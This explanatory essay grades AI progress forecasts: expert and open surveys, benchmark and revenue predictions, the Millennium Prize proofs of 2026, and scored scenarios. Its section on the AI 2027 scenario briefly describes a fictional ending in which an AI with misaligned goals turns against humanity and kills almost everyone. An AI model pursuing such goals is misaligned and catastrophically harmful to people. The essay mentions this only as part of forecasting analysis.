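One of LEAP's most prominent results meant something different from what the institute first reported. The first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems can match or surpass the best human minds, and no freelance software engineer can outperform them. Murphy and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper, released on 10 November 2025, that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

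But respondents had forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, rather than that probability. People with very different beliefs can forecast the same vote share.

Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", and so gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%. The expected vote share equals the probability that "rapid" wins only if the panel will be unanimous, which is unlikely for a panel that disagrees as much as this one.

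Readers pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected its wording by 25 November. The institute now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The same change applies to the 28% that the paper had reported as the chance of slow progress. The correction weakens one of the paper's comparisons between the panel and the heads of AI companies, who expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

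In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question more clearly. Panelists gave the probability that, at some point before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80%. That figure is a probability because the question asked for the chance that the vote would pass a set threshold.

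## Open surveys that asked for AI forecasts one year ahead

Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose experts the institute selects, an open survey accepts anyone who finds it. This makes it cheap to run, but it mostly attracts people who already follow AI. The most useful one for year-ahead forecasts ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Its organisers were AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations, and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI.

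The organisers recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. One might expect people with these views to overestimate AI progress, so it is more telling when they underestimate it.

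| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
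| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its weapons risk rating to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk rating to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

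"o3" is a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, the code that a model starts with scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. "Weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A fourth risk question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

### Benchmark scores

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the outcome stood at 66.3%, but the later correction to 72.6% doubled the error. The OSWorld comparison is only rough, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain, because it covers only five of the seven problems and nobody had tested two of the strongest models of late 2025 on them.

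The largest miss was on Cybench, at 20 percentage points. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard, and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. But part of the error came from the survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score was 35%, without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the miss.

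The starting figure for SWE-bench Verified was misleading in the other direction. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because the model had five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. Some respondents still started from about 72% and assumed that scores would soon reach the test's ceiling. Others expected fast progress because AI companies compete for high scores on this benchmark. The median respondent expected a single model to solve slightly more than 87% of the problems, which is the share solved by at least one of the models that Epoch AI has run on the benchmark.

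### How o3 changed the answers

When the survey opened, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24%, already above the median forecast earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who responded before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who responded after it.

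The overall median of 40% is therefore weak evidence of how well respondents understood the benchmark. It fell between one group's forecasts, which were far too low, and a larger group's, which were somewhat too high. It came within a point of the outcome partly because of how many people happened to answer in each period. Respondents who answered in late December or January also had less reason to trust o3's score than they may have thought. The score came from OpenAI's own testing, and the best result Epoch AI later measured for o3 was 18.7%. Even so, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who answered about half a year later, forecast only 31%.

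The o3 announcement also makes the leaderboard hard to interpret, because a fair ranking would compare people only with others who had the same information. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 respondents together, of whom 138 answered before o3 was announced and 275 after. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before the announcement.

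### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected such machines later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second +0.059, on a leaderboard scale where higher is better and totals run from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

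The AI Futures Project suggests that the world is "naively" on track for human-level machines in 2030, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date for such machines. The comparison between the two groups undermines this argument, because if people with later dates predicted the scores just as well, the scores aren't evidence for 2030 over a later date. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about how much a high score has to do with replacing human workers, and a year of test results can't settle that disagreement.

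### Why the revenue forecast was too low by half

The median respondent expected the three companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, which was 53% of the actual $30.4 billion.

One possible explanation is that respondents confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower for a growing company. Epoch AI doubts this. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the yearly total. The figures respondents started from were also annualised, so multiplying them by an expected growth rate would still give an annualised figure.

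The starting figure was a bigger problem. The $4.7 billion total included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Actual growth during 2025 was therefore about 4.8 times. The median forecast implies growth of 3.4 times from the figure that respondents saw. The miss can be split into these two parts:

$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \underbrace{\frac{6.4}{4.7}}_{\text{old starting figure}} \times \underbrace{\frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7}}_{\text{growth too low}} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40 \approx 1.9$$

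The outdated starting figure and the low growth estimate each account for about half of the miss. With the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion and the same growth rate, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to the growth estimate, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. But the median answer implied that revenue would more than triple.

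Respondents could have noticed the problem, because AI Digest printed the date beside each figure. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or 2.25 times in eight months. Another 16 months at that pace would have brought it to $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's had gone from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that pace gives $6.3 billion. With xAI unchanged at $100 million, the total is about $24.6 billion. Forecasting that total would have removed 60% of the error in dollars. This calculation uses only the figures on the page, though it is easier to pick a good trend after seeing the outcome.

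It also shows why a single growth rate for the total was likely to be too low. Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI, so its share of the total rose and pulled the combined growth rate up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project) reports that OpenAI reached about $20 billion, close to the $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario.

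A few weeks of extra information did not help much. Nine people answered the same question on Metaculus in February 2025, and their median forecast was $18.2 billion. They gave only a one in four chance of anything above $26.2 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that if even these enthusiastic respondents underestimated revenue, AI may be a bigger deal than people thought. That is fair for the part of the error that came from growth, but the outdated figure would have misled optimists and sceptics alike. The respondents overestimated the rise in public concern about technology, which they expected to more than quadruple but which rose by less than half.

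### Three risk ratings

OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. All three of the increases that resolved did happen, and the median respondent had given them chances of 60%, 30% and 65%. The Brier score is

$$\frac{(1-0.60)^2 + (1-0.30)^2 + (1-0.65)^2}{3} = \frac{0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225}{3} \approx 0.26$$

That score is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that models could help experts devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving enough help to people with only basic training, and respondents did not expect that within the year.

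Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. Even if the three probabilities had been exactly right, all three events would have happened about 12% of the time if they were independent, and more often if they tended to happen together.

The score also depends on how the weapons question was resolved. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the rating system that the questions referred to. In May, Binksmith and colleagues planned to resolve the weapons question as ambiguous because the new system tracked that risk differently, but the organisers later resolved it as Yes. Without that question, the Brier score for the other two would be 0.14, which is fairly good.

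### Intervals that are too narrow

AI Digest also let respondents give 80% prediction intervals.

| Question | Intervals given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Overall, 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only seven outcomes, and each one made many intervals right or wrong at once. Most respondents also skipped the intervals, and those who gave them may have been more careful than the rest.

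Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, found much worse overconfidence in his own survey. In November 2024, he asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of the questions, readers gave a probability, and for the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat.

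Carlini (2025) could tell that readers were overconfident before the results were known. Their 90% ranges should miss only about a tenth of the time. But on the programming question, no answer from 0 to 100% fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the readers would be wrong whatever the result.

A well-calibrated group can get a low figure on one question through bad luck, but Carlini reports the same overconfidence across all the questions. The method can show that ranges are too narrow, but not whether readers expected too much or too little, and both groups gave narrow ranges. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others gave a range for the best AI programmer that ended below the level of the average contestant, which Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 had probably passed before they answered.

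His readers had to forecast two to five years ahead, which is harder than forecasting one year ahead. AI Digest also printed recent scores beside each question, which may have reminded people how quickly the scores were changing.

### One forecaster's scored predictions

Ajeya Cotra, who had compared the Hypermind forecasts with the results in 2023, came third in the AI Digest survey. She answered on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, so she had less information than most respondents. Despite her high rank, her errors were large. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. She had misread the revenue question as asking for the year's total, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. But she thinks she got her answer by multiplying the outdated starting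 figure. If so, the misreading didn't affect her forecast.

In mid-January 2026 Cotra published a new set of forecasts. They included five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, each paired with a harder task in the same field that she gave about 20%. Pairs like these are a good check on a forecaster's confidence, because AI would manage many of the harder tasks if she were too cautious and fail at many of the easier ones if she were too optimistic. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the status of the forecasts as of 13 August.

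| Field | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | Not done |
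| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent original text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The last verdict is ambiguous because AI systems had settled more than a dozen open conjectures and other research questions, but several people doubted that the systems could write up the work well enough without help. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considers the prediction "beaten in spirit".

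She concludes that AI is reaching such tasks 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but the count in the table doesn't show that. If the chance of success was spread evenly over the period, a task with probability $p$ by December had a chance of $1-(1-p)^{0.6}$ by 13 August, when 60% of the time had passed. Her original probabilities then imply that AI would have completed about 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by that date. It had actually completed about three of the easier tasks and either none or one of the harder ones, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts. Her case for faster progress therefore depends on how early or easily AI managed particular tasks, and it is strongest in mathematics.

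Caution is also warranted because Cotra graded herself, with help from two AI models that disagreed about the birthday party. She set no exact limit on the computing each attempt could use, and she notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. She now thinks the two video tasks were too close in difficulty.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. The survey closed on 25 January. Cotra's January forecasts cover several of the same topics. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have bet on copies of two of the survey's questions.

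Revenue has again grown quickly. Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a one in five chance of less than $60 billion and a one in five chance of more than $300 billion. You and Bye estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by late August. Their combined revenue had doubled in about four months, and another doubling at that pace would bring it to roughly $210 billion by the end of the year, nearly twice Cotra's median but well within her range.

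The total is approximate because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Using the same rule for both would change the total, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

One of the copied questions is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. The record in January was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra's forecast of 169 continued the trend. The forecast in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was somewhat higher, with a 62% chance of 170 or more. Cotra worked out that an index of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, but guessed that the real score would be nearer 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a test. The top FrontierMath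 score had reached 94% by September.

Her forecast for software tasks looked too low even sooner. In January, when the longest time horizon METR had measured at a 50% success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by December. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she says she would now guess more than 100 hours. Her forecasts were too high for most benchmarks in 2025 but too low for at least two measures in 2026, so a forecaster who lowered every 2026 forecast to correct for the 2025 errors would have done worse.

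The other copied question is how quickly these time horizons double. The organisers fit a line through the logarithms of the record-setting results from the preceding twelve months and calculate the doubling time from its slope. Cotra's original forecast implied a doubling time of about five months, and her revised guess implied less than three. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance that it would be less than four months.

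Fitting a line makes the answer less dependent on a single model's score, but it can't make up for a lack of long tasks. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is within half an hour of Cotra's starting point for the year, and the high end is nearly three times her original forecast for the end of the year.

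## Surveys of AI researchers, and the forecasts about mathematics

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, invites researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences to take its surveys, whereas AI Digest's survey was open to anyone. For its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The questions have hardly changed since, as its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes, so answers from different years can be compared. Many of the answers are dates decades away, but AI reached several milestones within months of one survey, so the forecasts for those milestones test how well researchers predict the near future.

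### How answers become a date

Researchers answer in one of two forms. Some give the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI will reach a milestone. Others give the chance that AI will reach it by fixed years, such as 2026 and 2036. Either form yields a few points, and the analysts fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through them, which is researcher $i$'s probability that the milestone arrives by year $t$. They then average the curves of all $N$ researchers:

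$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year when $F(t)$ reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. For example, if three researchers put the chance by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 35%, the average is 55%, so the headline date falls before 2050 even though two of the three think a later date is more likely.

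Researchers' forecasts change with the form of the question, though they shouldn't. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) gives an example from a 2016 AI Impacts survey. When asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting images into new classes, researchers said 2020, but when asked for the chance by 2026, they still said 50%.

The wording of the question matters far more. One question is when machines will do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another is when they will be able to do so for every *occupation*.

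| Survey | Researchers | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, so the date forecast for every job should never be later than the date for every task. In 2016 it was 77 years later. AI Impacts gave participants random subsets of the questions, according to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so differences between the people answering each question are unlikely to explain the gap. The question about every job came after a list of specific jobs, which may have reminded respondents of jobs that are hard to automate.

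The 2023 results, from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, show the largest change between rounds. The two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. Even so, the choice of question made a bigger difference than this change in every round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that some of the 2016 respondents gave later dates in a separate 2019 survey, with their combined date for human-level machines moving from 2062 to 2076.

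### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Nobody can grade the dates for human-level machines yet, but Alexander graded the milestone forecasts in 2023 and found them "just right". He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median researcher expected and six that came later or were overdue. AI wrote the essay and won at poker in the expected years. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% interval. They had been nearly certain that AI would by then beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

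Levermore (2023) reached a similar conclusion using a Brier score. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have worsened to 0.26 if all their forecasts had been 1.5 times as far away, or to 0.29 if they had been closer by the same factor. That is decent evidence against a bias toward dates that were too early or too late. However, the score gives little evidence that the researchers knew which milestones would come first, because giving every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22.

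Alexander's count also has problems. His table actually contains eight late or overdue milestones, though one was late by only half a year. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026, as did nine others that AI had not reached. In 2023 a milestone dated 2026 could count as early but not yet as late, so a roughly even tally then doesn't show that the forecasts were balanced. Those fifteen medians, all exactly ten years out, also look more like a round number than fifteen separate estimates.

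The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Alexander's medians put 28 of the 32 milestones in 2026 or earlier, whereas the paper on the 2016 survey, which uses average probabilities, reports that researchers expected 20 within ten years.

Deciding when AI has met a milestone is harder still. Alexander calls his grading "hard and subjective", and his tables are inconsistent. One lists AI as able to model a scene from video by 2021 and transcribe accented speech as well as a person by 2022, but another marks both as not yet done. Without those two, only four milestones came early. Levermore changed his mind about two others, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining an AI's moves in a game, and this raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. He could also consider only what companies had made public. The survey was about what would be *feasible*, so a milestone that nobody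 has seriously attempted looks late even if AI could have met it.

### The 2022 survey did much worse

AI Impacts asked researchers about the same milestones again in the summer of 2022. Alexander judged in 2023 that AI had reached nine of them, all before the median dates in the new survey. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

Some of these questions asked about milestones that AI had already met. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected that level of play in 2027. They may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question, since surveys rarely ask for forecasts of things that have already happened. But that can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four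 and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable instead of a date. The two surveys were six years apart, and the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later between them. That is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. If people always say "six years" for a fairly hard task, they look prescient when they answer six years before it happens and foolish when they answer a few months before.

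The expected dates for the mathematics milestones moved earlier. The date for AI to prove theorems fit for top journals went from 2066 to 2037, and the date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a contest for university students, went from 2051 to 2027. These were two of the largest revisions in the survey, but the new date for proving theorems was still far too late.

### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

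In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six became common examples of what AI could not do. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that many of his colleagues would once have said the time to panic was when AI solved them.

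VentureBeat and Todd report what researchers expected in AI Impacts' surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports the latest forecast, which came from leading human and AI forecasters.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast for AI solving such a problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 50% chance by about 2050 |
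| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median date about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | Before the event | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, smooth three-dimensional motion can break down in a finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The question had been open for roughly 90 years. An unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours, running as up to 10,000 agents at once. Another model then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

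On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, working with internal Claude models. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The median date that researchers gave in December 2024 was therefore about 28 years too late.

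### Which forecasts were wrong

LEAP's forecast for 2027 will probably count as too high. Its question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before doing so. It took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the question for 2027 will resolve No, even though AI has solved two of the problems.

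The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The jump after 2027 reflects both the waiting period and his view of AI. Many of the panelists with low forecasts cited the same rule, so the panel's 20% for 2030 combines doubts about mathematics with the effect of the waiting period. The rule can't explain the AI researchers' forecast of 2054, so that forecast is the clearest miss.

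The 5% forecast from the summer of 2026 is harder to judge. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and the model that solved Navier–Stokes did not start training until late August, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The Riemann proof eleven weeks later makes bad luck a less plausible explanation, although the same advance in AI probably led to both results.

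That forecast was also less pessimistic than it looks. A 5% chance over half a year is about 10% a year, while a median date of 2054, forecast at the end of 2024, implies only about 2.3% a year if the chance is the same every year. The two groups are different, but the later one clearly took the possibility more seriously, though still not seriously enough.

### Why most forecasters missed it

Many forecasters thought that success on benchmarks was weak evidence that AI would make new discoveries. One mathematician on the LEAP panel noted that students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while Millennium problems "can consume entire careers". Others noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Todd, whose FrontierMath forecasts were also too low, expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems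 that need a new idea.

The distinction was reasonable, and the gap was real in 2025, but it was a mistake to assume that it would take a long time to close. A benchmark of unsolved research problems would have been a more direct measure, and Epoch AI did introduce one, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Some of the panel's pessimists made the stronger claim that current language models could never do this kind of work and that AI would need entirely new architectures, but the proofs came too soon for that to be right.

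Forecasters also failed to move their dates earlier as AI improved. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the AI researchers' date moved about four years later. A Metaculus question asks when an AI system working independently will solve a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median answer was December 2033. By June 2026, after AI had won Olympiad gold and made large gains on FrontierMath, the median was December 2035, and the chance of success before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%. Only 14 people had answered by the first date and 17 by the second, so one or two newcomers could have shifted the median, and some of the others may never have revisited their forecasts.

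Past cases offered little help. LEAP panelists who gave low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. That is a rate of 4% a year, which gives about a 20% chance by the end of 2030, the same as the median expert's forecast. The match may be a coincidence, but a panelist who knew nothing about AI could have reached the same number. The rate came from a period when only people were working on the problems, so it could not reflect what would happen once a company could put thousands of agents on one of them for a few days.

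The timing also depended on such decisions. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it launched the effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been resolved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with the help of AI models for almost a year, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Outsiders could not have known any of this in early summer.

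### Who foresaw it, and whether that shows skill

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the kind of achievement and only about two months off on the timing, but another company achieved it. His forecast also relied on private knowledge of a project, which is different from skill at forecasting. The president of the Clay Institute, who had no such project to promote, said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems.

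In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted the breakthrough. Todd reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Traders on the play-money site Manifold took the possibility fairly seriously that month, but their estimates were inconsistent. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%, while a smaller market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave 55% to the years from 2025 to 2029.

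Working closely with the technology did not guarantee an accurate forecast. OpenAI tried its new model on all six open problems at the start of September, and within days it had solved one. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

Mayland explained his reasoning, which makes it easier to assess. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, and he had to decide whether it was hype. He also thought he was more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it, because mathematicians' existing AI tools would not get worse. His 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median, and it will score better than the median if the Clay Institute recognises either proof in time.

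One correct forecast isn't enough to distinguish judgement from luck, particularly when so many people made forecasts. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so some were bound to look right whatever happened. The panel answers new questions every month, so the institute could check whether the experts who were optimistic about mathematics also forecast electricity use and drug discovery more accurately, or whether they just expected more of AI everywhere.

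## Scenarios and public predictions by named individuals

The AI forecasts that reach the most readers come from individuals and small groups, not panels. Some are single sentences from company leaders or their critics, and others are scenarios, which describe a possible future as a story. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in early 2027, and by the end of the year it has AI that outperforms the best humans at every intellectual task. In one ending the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down and its AI does not turn against humanity.

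### Why a scenario is hard to score

A scenario usually gives no probabilities, and its claims depend on one another. If AI improves more slowly than the story assumes, dozens of later claims miss their dates for the same reason. The authors may also think many of the details are unlikely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story. They included those goals anyway because they thought a specific guess was more useful than a vague one.

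A story made up only of the likeliest events would also be unrealistic. Lifland imagines a dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the likeliest outcome would leave it out every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is

$$1-0.97^{24}\approx 52\%$$

A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, and each one will probably turn out wrong. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* had too few.

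Dates cause a similar problem, because the most likely single year (the mode) can differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. *AI 2027* used the mode. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's programming was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing the old mode with the new medians, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

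The authors' own estimates implied that events would more likely than not lag behind the story, so the fact that they did is only mild evidence that the authors expected too much. The size of the lag is more informative.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the first three years. The grader scored every statement that could reasonably count as a prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the same scale Arb Research had used for predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

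| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The predictions for 2022 were made at most about seventeen months ahead, so they are the closest to year-ahead forecasts. Accuracy seems to fall for predictions further ahead, but a gap as large as the one between the 2022 and 2024 predictions would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

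Some of the essay's predictions were impressive. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ calculations, and that by 2023 AI models would earn back their training costs within a year or so. Others were easy, such as "the hype is building" for 2022. The grader rated every clearly wrong prediction as at least moderately difficult, which suggests Kokotajlo's misses came from taking risks. One miss was the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 because most people who wanted a chatbot already had one.

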